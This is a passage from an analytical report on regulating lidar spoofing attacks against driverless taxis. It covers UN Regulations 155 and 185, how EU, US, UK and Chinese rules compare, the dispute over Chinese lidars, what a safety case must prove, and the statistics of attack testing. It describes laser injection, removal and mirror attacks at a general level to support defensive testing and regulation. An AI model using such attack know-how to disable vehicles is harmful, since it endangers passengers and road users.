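*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the main cybersecurity rules for type approval. It was in force long before the new rules on automated driving, and the EU applies it to all new cars. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protection before approval.

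The regulation never mentions lidar. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and four entries come close to a laser attack:

- **Spoofed messages (4.1).** The examples are messages between vehicles and signals from navigation satellites. The required protection is to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. A pulse fingerprint does something similar for light, but a lidar echo is not a message in the ordinary sense.
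- **Information from an untrusted source (6.1).** This could describe a false laser pulse if "information" includes light. The entry belongs to a group about communication channels, however, and it requires the same protection as spoofed messages.
- **Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" (16.3).** This is the best match if "sensors" includes lidar. But the words could also mean only wireless sensors, such as those that report tyre pressure, because the group concerns the vehicle's external connections. The listed protection is security for systems with remote access, which would not stop a laser.
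- **Manipulation of the information a sensor collects (32.1).** The example is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without altering any software, just as a laser does. But the listed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and a person with a laser 100 metres away never touches the car.

Elsewhere, the annex suggests a more suitable protection against manipulated sensor data, which is to compare data from different sources. The advice is meant for attempts to deceive monitoring systems, but it would also suit a taxi that compares its lidar with cameras and radar. The frustum attack shows that this comparison has to include distance.

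Although the list fits laser attacks badly, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" and, if a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient, provide another. After more than a decade of published laser attacks, a manufacturer that relies on lidar would struggle to argue that the risk is irrelevant. On this reading, Regulation 155 already requires it to assess laser attacks, though not explicitly.

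The case for including mirrors is weaker. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but it does not define "cyber". A laser overwhelms or deceives an electronic receiver, whereas a mirror only changes the path of the lidar's own light, which an authority could reasonably treat as a matter of driving performance. In that case, the company should examine mirror attacks under Regulation 185 instead.

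Regulation 155 also requires physical tests, but the authority tests only a sample of the protective measures and concentrates on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. If the manufacturer rates a laser attack as low risk because it assumes that only a large research team could carry it out, the authority is less likely to test the lidar. The authority can still test it, because the regulation does not limit sampling to high risks, and can refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is incomplete.

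Before authorities first grant an approval, they must share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with other authorities in a UN database. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. This lets authorities agree on how to treat lasers without changing the regulation. If one authority began asking for tests of lidar spoofing, others could copy its method or challenge an approval granted without such tests.

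The duties after approval address laser attacks better than the threat list does. Manufacturers must keep the risk assessment current and check whether their protection still works against newly discovered threats. They must report the results to the authority at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks. When Sato and colleagues showed in 2025 that an adaptive laser could defeat pulse fingerprinting, a company whose taxi relied on that protection would have had good reason to revisit its assessment. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it can demand a remedy or withdraw the company's cybersecurity certificate.

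### Whether a laser attack is a reportable incident

Regulation 185 adds a duty to report safety problems during service. The draft guidance explains which cybersecurity incidents count, and a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would change the definition. The earlier wording covered a compromised "safety-relevant ECU" (electronic control unit, a computer that controls part of the vehicle) and a manipulated control channel of the automated driving system. The proposal would remove the wording about the control channel and cover any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant unit, instead of a compromised unit. Reports would also have to be consistent with Regulation 155 where it applies.

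The drafting group met in July 2026 and accepted many changes to the guidance, including some on reporting, but the published summary of the meeting does not show whether this proposal was among them. The guidance will not be final before March 2027.

The earlier wording would probably exclude the roadside laser. The laser does not compromise a control unit, because the taxi's computer runs the correct software and processes the data as intended. The laser also does not manipulate a control channel, unless that term includes the light entering the lidar.

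The proposed wording is broader in one respect, because a threat would be enough even if nobody had broken into a unit. Regulation 155 defines a threat as a possible cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A laser that makes the taxi hit a car meets that part of the definition. But the threat must also be "to" a control unit, and an engineer could argue that the laser threatens the measurement, not the computer. Whether the wording applies might depend on the company counting the lidar's own electronics as a safety-relevant control unit.

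A definition based on the effect would avoid this problem. It could cover any deliberate signal, object or data change that makes the system misjudge its surroundings. The company would then have to report a laser attack whether or not it affected a control unit. It would also have to report mirrors if it had reason to think someone had placed them deliberately.

If the laser causes a crash, other reporting rules may apply whatever the cause. The definition matters most for attacks that don't cause a crash, which could give a company and its regulator early warning. Another proposal, from the standards body SAE, could make such events easier to dismiss, because it would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify this within the operational design domain. If one person with a laser caused three unexplained stops in a million miles, the stops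 might look harmless on that test, even though their past frequency would be a poor guide to the next month.

The European Commission is studying indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. In an October 2026 paper, it tested several on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

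Both indicators depend on the other vehicle's position. If a car calculates them from the same lidar data that it uses for driving, a removal attack makes the road look safe. While the stopped car is missing from the data, the taxi calculates no time to collision. When the stopped car reappears 30 metres ahead, with the taxi travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the value jumps to 1.8 seconds. Such a jump would be a useful warning sign, because real cars rarely appear suddenly in an open lane.

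Regulation 155 also requires vehicles to provide data for forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. For a laser attack, that would mean saving at least a short recording of the point cloud, including its brightness values. Whether companies save this data will again depend on whether they regard a laser attack as a cyberattack.

### How the main jurisdictions compare

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation remains in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from March 2026. The original rules cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area or between fixed hubs, as well as automated valet parking. The approval authority assesses the safety concept, audits the safety management system and tests the vehicle. Cybersecurity approval is separate, under Regulation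 155, so both assessments can miss a laser attack, just as two teams of engineers can.

The United States has no federal approval process for an automated car's driving ability. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Its list of 15 possible chapters includes the safety case, work zones and data monitoring, but no chapter title mentions cybersecurity or sensor interference. In separate cybersecurity guidance from 2022, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider lidar jamming and spoofing. That guidance is more explicit than anything in Regulation 155, but it is also voluntary.

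California has more power before launch, because a company needs a Department of Motor Vehicles permit to operate driverless cars. The state can also restrict a permit quickly, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. It could do the same after a laser attack only if someone recognised the attack.

The UK is building a new system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to put fully into effect in 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency already handles cybersecurity approvals and expects manufacturers to pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk. The government and the agency have also proposed examining whether suppliers could get separate approval for an automated driving system before a manufacturer installs it. This could avoid repeated assessments, but they acknowledge that suppliers might withhold information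 and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For laser attacks, separate approval would work only if the supplier also disclosed how the system responds to false lidar points in a particular vehicle.

China has chosen a compulsory national standard, GB 44721. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which drive without that fallback. China told a UN working party that its regulation builds on the draft global text but contains additional and more detailed provisions. If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must reach a minimum-risk state and must be able to change lanes to do so. This requirement protects against a laser attack only if the system first detects that something is wrong.

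| Rules | Who judges safety before launch | Evidence required | Compulsory sensor-attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Approval authority | Audited management system, safety case, virtual, track and road tests | None in public summaries; an assessor may be able to add one |
| EU | Approval authority | Safety concept, audit and tests, plus cybersecurity approval | None known; the authority can choose one under Regulation 155 |
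| US, federal | Manufacturer | Self-certification to general vehicle standards; guidance on safety cases is voluntary | None |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, through permits | Permit application with test evidence | None known |
| UK (new system in preparation) | Government | Proof of driving at least as safely as a careful and competent human | None known |
| China (from July 2027) | National authorities | Compliance with GB 44721 | None in public summaries |

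These systems differ less on laser attacks than on most other risks. An approval authority can demand evidence before launch, but none of the rules seems to require it to ask for a lidar spoofing test. A US manufacturer may test thoroughly against lasers though no law requires it, while a European one may obtain approval after the risk is rated low. The legal system alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular car resists an attack.

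### The dispute over Chinese lidars

In the United States, the political debate about lidar security mostly concerns where the sensors come from. In 2024, the Defense Department put Hesai on a list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. Hesai denied this and sued, but a federal court upheld the listing in 2025. In December 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a law to phase out Chinese lidars. The Commerce Department had already banned Chinese automated-driving software from vehicles of future model years, but the rule does not cover the lidar itself.

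Supporters of a ban fear that a manufacturer under pressure from the Chinese government could install hidden functions, collect data or disable many sensors at once. Idaho National Laboratory's review of Chinese lidars focuses on such risks. In Europe, *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) also treats supply chains as a security matter. The NIS Cooperation Group, made up of national cybersecurity authorities, carried out this assessment with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

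The lidar malware in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* showed that the concern is technically plausible. But that experiment used a sensor from Ouster, an American manufacturer, and is not evidence that any Chinese manufacturer has tampered with its lidars.

Banning Chinese lidars would do little about roadside lasers, because resistance to false light depends on the sensor's design. The VLP-16, the only lidar in which Sato and colleagues could create chosen shapes in 2023, came from the American company Velodyne. The XT32, from the Chinese company Hesai, resisted removal attacks much better until the adaptive attack of 2025. A car maker could therefore make laser attacks easier by replacing a Chinese sensor with an American one. The VLP-16 belongs to an older generation, so the comparison doesn't show that American lidars are generally weaker.

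A regulator would need different evidence to judge a lidar's supplier and the sensor's resistance to spoofing. It could assess the supplier by inspecting the lidar's software, its update process and the data it sends out. To assess resistance to spoofing, it would have to expose the sensor to false light and observe how the whole vehicle responds. Neither check could replace the other, because a lidar could be vulnerable to spoofing without containing malicious code, or the reverse.

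## What a safety case would have to prove about lidar attacks

A company that follows UL 4600 or the new UN rules has to write a safety case, but it largely decides for itself what to include about lidar manipulation. The example below is a small safety case for the driverless taxi from the earlier sections, which drives on city streets at up to 60 kilometres an hour with nobody on board who could take over. The main claim is that the taxi remains acceptably safe when someone outside it manipulates its lidar.

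The company has to define "acceptably" in measurable terms. On a dry road with a one-second delay, the taxi needs 36.5 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour. The company might therefore promise that in at least 99 percent of attacks, the taxi either recognises a stopped car from 40 metres away or is already driving slowly enough to stop. It also needs a limit for false objects, for example that they never keep the taxi stopped in a traffic lane for more than a minute. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

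### Six claims and what could defeat them

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats:** the company has considered every plausible attack | A list based on published attacks and an analysis of the taxi's own software, checked by outsiders | A new attack, or a known one that the team dismissed as impractical |
| **Sensor limits:** the company knows what false signals can do to this lidar | Laser, radio and mirror tests on the production sensor | A stronger laser or a change in the sensor's hardware |
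| **Recognition:** the taxi still finds road users when lidar points are missing or false | Error rates with and without an attack, for all sensors together | Attacks optimised against the detector, or darkness that weakens the cameras |
| **Attack detection:** the software recognises manipulation in time | Detection rates, and false-alarm rates on ordinary drives | An attacker who knows the check, or a mirror that leaves no noise |
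| **Safe response:** the taxi then avoids a collision without creating another danger | Tests of the whole vehicle, from the start of the attack until it is safe again | An attacker who wants the taxi to stop |
| **Monitoring:** the company will find and fix weaknesses after release | Detailed recordings, trained investigators and deadlines for action | Recordings that cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary error |

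A safety case would need an argument as well as test reports. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the evidence from the argument, which has to explain how each document helps to show that no unreasonable risk remains.

The claim about threats is the hardest to complete. Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph for each published attack, tracing the error from the false signal to the vehicle's movement and noting the conditions for each step. Two experts drew each graph independently, then resolved their differences. The analysis revealed 12 attack paths that a list of threats copied from earlier research would have missed. A list limited to false and missing objects would also omit attacks on the vehicle's estimated position, such as those by Nagata and colleagues.

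A team can also know about an attack and wrongly dismiss it. In 2024, Guesmi and Shafique called one laser attack "highly impractical" in real driving because the attacker would have to keep aiming at a moving sensor. A few months later, Sato and colleagues published their tests at 60 kilometres an hour. The company should therefore date each decision to exclude an attack and record what finding would reopen it.

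A feature named in a data sheet is poor evidence for the claim about sensor limits. Sato's group found that ordinary high-frequency removal could erase every point in a 20-degree sector on the Livox Mid-360, even though this lidar has pulse fingerprinting, which largely stopped the same attack on two Hesai lidars.

The safety case must also justify how it combines its claims. *The missing link* (2021) presents a template for connecting the safety of a whole vehicle to the performance of its perception software, and warns that rigour is hard to ensure when the steps of the argument are informal. Suppose that the attack detector misses 10 percent of removal attacks and the cameras miss 5 percent of stopped cars. If these errors are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of encounters, which meets the company's limit of 1 percent. But these rates may be correct only for conditions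 that the attacker did not choose. An attacker could choose an unlit street where the cameras miss 40 percent of stopped cars, and vary the laser's firing so that the detector misses half of the attacks. Both would then fail in 20 percent of encounters.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the company stages 300 encounters in which a laser hides a stopped car, and the taxi stops safely every time. If p is the chance of failure in each encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

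p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a company runs about 300 trials without a failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The upper bound after n trials without a failure is approximately 3/n, so the company would need about 3,000 such trials to get below 0.1 percent.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. To calculate that chance, the company would have to assume how likely various failure rates were before the test. A test with no failures provides so little data that these assumptions could largely determine the answer.

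With one failure, the company can still show a failure rate below 1 percent, but it needs 473 trials instead of 299, or 628 if there are two failures. It has to choose the number of trials in advance and count every one. If it repairs the software after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The independence of trials matters as much as their number. Sato's group made four runs at 60 kilometres an hour, which together gave about 168 scans over the last 70 metres. If a company ran a test of the same size and its taxi detected the pedestrian in every scan, treating the scans as independent would put the failure rate below 1.8 percent. But neighbouring scans show nearly the same scene, so it is much safer to count four drives, and four successes only rule out failure rates above 53 percent.

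The result also applies only to the mixture of attacks and conditions that the company sampled. If the company divided the 300 trials equally among six kinds of attack, 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for each kind is below 5.8 percent. If all the trials took place on a dry, straight road, they put no upper limit on the failure rate on a wet bend.

### Why an attacker who adapts breaks the inference

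Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure in a randomly selected driving scenario. For a finite list of scenarios, their formula becomes

θ = Σ I(x) × Op(x)

where x is one exact scenario, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the share of normal operation that the scenario makes up. Testers can estimate θ by sampling scenarios in the same proportions. For rain and worn-out parts, those proportions do not depend on where the vehicle is weak. An attacker can look for a scenario in which I(x) is 1 and then repeat it, so the rate during attacks may approach 100 percent however small θ was.

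Suppose the taxi fails in one of every 1,000 combinations of laser position, timing and target. A company that tries 300 random combinations has a 74 percent chance of finding no failure. An attacker who tries 5,000 on a copy of the software has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one. If that combination also works on the road, the attacker can use it repeatedly.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes a more extreme case, in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a neural network that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs from a specially constructed dataset. Nobody has proved the same for lidar detectors, but the example shows that a very low error rate on random inputs does not guarantee that errors are hard to find.

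A good test result can quickly lose its value when a new attack appears. The Hesai XT32 had no collisions in 70 simulated runs of one attack. If those runs were independent, they would put the collision rate for that attack below 4.2 percent, but they give no limit for the adaptive attack that followed two years later. Similarly, *Motivating the Rules* counts 18 proposed defences for image recognition that later researchers found to be weaker than first reported.

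Testing against an adaptive attacker therefore requires a search for failures. If three experts with full access to the software find no successful attack in 200 hours, the company can report that effort, but it cannot convert the hours into a failure rate. The experts should know how the defences work. Sun and colleagues assumed attackers would know this when they designed their own defences, although the attacker in their attack experiments did not have full access to the software.

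*Motivating the Rules* also suggests a way to check how well the testers searched for attacks. An attacker who knows more can still do anything a less informed attacker can, so extra knowledge should never make attacks less successful. If the taxi appears to resist informed attackers better than uninformed ones, the testers probably searched badly.

### When the attacker wants the taxi to stop

A taxi that stops whenever its lidar data look suspicious could pass all 300 trials, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser decide where it stops. Jonathan Petit, who presented the first lidar spoofing attack in 2015, told IEEE Spectrum in *Researcher Hacks Self-driving Car Sensors* that false signals could keep a car from moving at all. Route Fifty's *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to ‘see’ nonexistent obstacles* (2020), by researchers who had attacked Apollo's software, describes an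 "emergency brake attack" and an "AV freezing attack", both intended to leave the car stopped.

People have already exploited this behaviour without lasers. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗* reports that at about 3.30 a.m. on 9 May, a man in San Francisco kept a Waymo car from driving away by grabbing its front bumper. He and a second man then smashed the windscreen while a passenger was inside. A remote assistant called the police, but customer support refused to move the car because it was blocked. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a similar attack in January that trapped three passengers for six minutes. Five people on e-bikes surrounded another passenger's car, but he said he felt safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked. In each case, stopping protected the people outside the car but left the passengers within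 reach of anyone who meant them harm.

When many taxis stop at once, they also cause a different problem than a single stopped taxi does. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that crowds and road closures stranded about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove several. No attack was involved, but a false wall on a busy street could stop a line of cars in much the same way.

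Stopping can also prolong a laser attack. At 30 kilometres an hour, a taxi would cross the 110-metre range of Sato's equipment in about 13 seconds, whereas a taxi stopped within range can be attacked for as long as the laser stays on. Driving on slowly is safer only if the cameras and radar can reliably find obstacles without the lidar.

Swerving is not a simple alternative. Hallyburton and colleagues describe an attacker who mounts a laser on another car and creates false objects near it to make the automated car take evasive action. The claim about safe response therefore has to cover how hard the taxi brakes or swerves, where it stops and for how long, and how passengers can get away.

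### Whether lidar attacks deserve this much effort

A company could instead spend the money for these tests on testing how its cars handle construction zones or school buses. *Motivating the Rules* uses a stop sign to make the sceptics' argument. Researchers had altered signs so that image recognition software misread them, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

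Hackaday's *Spoofing lidar could blind autonomous vehicles to obstacles* (2022) applies similar reasoning to lidar. People can already make human drivers crash by throwing eggs or rocks from a bridge, and society relies mostly on the law to deter them. The article suggests treating people with roadside lasers the same way, though it acknowledges that some engineering will probably be necessary too.

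A recent case supports the sceptics on cost. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (3 December 2026) describes a man believed to have egged Waymo cars about 30 times since September and blocked some with traffic cones or his own car. Sato's group spent about $2,300 on parts for its laser equipment and used laboratory instruments and a laptop worth another $11,400 in total. The group says cheaper instruments could replace the most expensive one, but eggs and cones would still cost far less. The difference is smaller for mirror attacks, which *Seeing is Deceiving* presents as cheap and free of electronics.

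The Denver case also weakens the assumption that the law will deter attackers. Police had photographs and had identified the car, but the district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. Waymo disagrees, citing cleaning costs of up to $2,000 and cars taken out of service, and officials are still investigating. Prosecutors would treat a fatal crash far more seriously, but they would have to discover that someone had used a laser before they could charge the attacker.

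Those who take the threat more seriously argue that an attacker might have reasons to choose spoofing over rocks. Sato's group writes that spoofing attacks the driving technology directly, so someone might use it to damage a robotaxi service's reputation. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that obscuring or removing a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle attack on it, but that a less noticeable attack may remain usable for longer.

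The usual arguments for taking spoofing seriously hold up to different degrees:

- **It works remotely.** An attacker can hit a car from a distance but still has to set up equipment beside the road. Nobody can do this from another country.
- **It is repeatable.** Sato's group could keep up the adaptive attack on a stationary lidar for more than 100 seconds, and an attack that works on one sensor will probably work on others of the same model.
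- **It is hard to trace.** Passers-by would not see the laser light, but the car's lidar and cameras may have recorded evidence, if the company saves it.
- **It affects a whole fleet.** Cars with the same lidar and software share the same weakness, but a laser, unlike malware, reaches only the cars that pass it.

For someone who only wants to stop a taxi, a traffic cone is cheaper than a laser and probably more reliable, so the sceptics are convincing about most injection attacks. Their argument is weaker for removal attacks, because a simple attack such as throwing an egg is very unlikely to make a taxi drive into a stopped car and leave the company looking for a software fault. It is unknown how many people would want to cause such a crash, and a TARA rates the effort an attack takes, not its motive.

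A company can justify some tests without settling this dispute. Dirt, glass and other lidars can also corrupt lidar data, so a taxi that copes with a missing sector of the scan is safer even if nobody attacks it. *Motivating the Rules* makes the same point about stop signs, which self-driving cars have to cope with even when the wind has blown them over.

### Agreed attack suites and the risk of training for the test

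An agreed suite of attacks would let regulators compare different companies' vehicles. ATLAS already provides a suite for detectors, and each evaluation ran on a single graphics processor, so a company could repeat it with little hardware. However, ATLAS does not cover mirrors, radio interference or false positions, and it does not test the stages after the detector.

Tests with real vehicles take much longer. The company would need 300 hours on a closed track, or nearly eight working weeks, to test six kinds of attack with 300 ten-minute drives each. That would cover one software version in one set of conditions. There is also no natural point to stop adding scenarios. Zhao's group notes that even when a test suite covers every scenario on a company's list, the remaining risk is unknown.

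The main objection to a fixed suite is that developers will optimise for it. A developer could train a detector to reject the false cars in ATLAS and still leave it vulnerable to a false pedestrian. Something similar may already have happened with ordinary accuracy tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a training method that raises benchmark scores also makes detectors more likely to accept injected cars. *Motivating the Rules* criticises research on defences for similar reasons. It found that more than 50 papers used nearly the same rules and often a single measure of success.

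Assessors could publish part of the suite, keep the rest secret and replace some attacks every year. They could also reserve time to design attacks against the particular vehicle. The results would then be harder to compare from year to year, and a company that failed a secret test would find it harder to challenge the result. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since real attackers will not disclose their methods in advance.

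### Other proposals and what they would cost

**Reporting attack success alongside average accuracy** would take almost no extra work once a company has run the tests. It would expose weaknesses like MSF-8f's, which did not show up in its average accuracy in the ATLAS tests. The report should also give the error rate without an attack, the number of independent encounters and the effect on the vehicle.

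One objection is that publishing attack success rates would help attackers choose a target. To avoid this, a regulator could receive the full results and publish only a summary. Another objection is that developers might lower the attack success rate in ways that make ordinary failures more common. *Motivating the Rules* points out that many proposed defences increased the error rate on normal data. Publishing that error rate alongside the attack success rate would expose the trade-off.

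**Independent access to production systems** would address the largest gap in the evidence, because nobody appears to have published a lidar attack test on a robotaxi in service. Some internal testing probably exists. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed researchers and industry practitioners and found that 54 percent had done adversarial testing and 27 percent had tested sensors. It does not show how many had tested complete production vehicles against lidar attacks.

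The company would have to lend a vehicle and engineers, and the assessor would need a closed track and protection against laser injuries. The company could reasonably object that details of its countermeasures might leak. A confidentiality agreement would reduce that risk, but outsiders would then have to trust the assessor's summary.

**Retesting after updates** is necessary because a software change can alter the failure rate. Zhao's group lists updates as one reason that a constant failure rate may be a poor assumption. But running 300 physical trials per kind of attack after every monthly update would mean 3,600 trials a year for each kind, and waiting for the results could delay an urgent safety repair.

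A less demanding routine would replay recorded attacks through every new version and add 30 physical drives when the sensor, the detector or the braking response changes. Thirty drives without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, which is too weak to support the original claim. But the drives would almost certainly reveal an update that made the taxi fail half the time. For an urgent repair, the company could release the update first and complete the physical tests within a fixed period.

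**Attack-aware incident logs** would save the raw lidar data, including brightness, and the camera images whenever the taxi stops without a clear cause or an object suddenly appears in an open lane. A 64-beam lidar that takes about 2,650 measurements per beam each turn, at ten turns a second, produces up to 1.7 million points a second. At 16 bytes per point, a 30-second recording takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, so storage is affordable for rare events. However, investigators have to examine the recordings, and the images may show passers-by who never agreed to be filmed.

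Better logs also allow stronger statistical conclusions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines what an assessor can conclude when the data do not show which kinds of failure occurred. To stay cautious, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of failure kinds and uses the lowest. If each of two failures could be either of two kinds, there are three combinations.

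Suppose the taxi crashes once in 500 attack trials, and the log does not show whether the attack or an unrelated fault in the test equipment caused the crash. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.9 percent if the crash counts and 0.6 percent if it doesn't. The company likewise has to use 0.9 percent unless its recording shows that the equipment caused the crash.

A company may still hesitate to keep such logs, because any suspicious recording could become evidence in a lawsuit or trigger a report to the regulator. If regulators required the same recordings from every operator, a careful company would not look worse than one that saved nothing.
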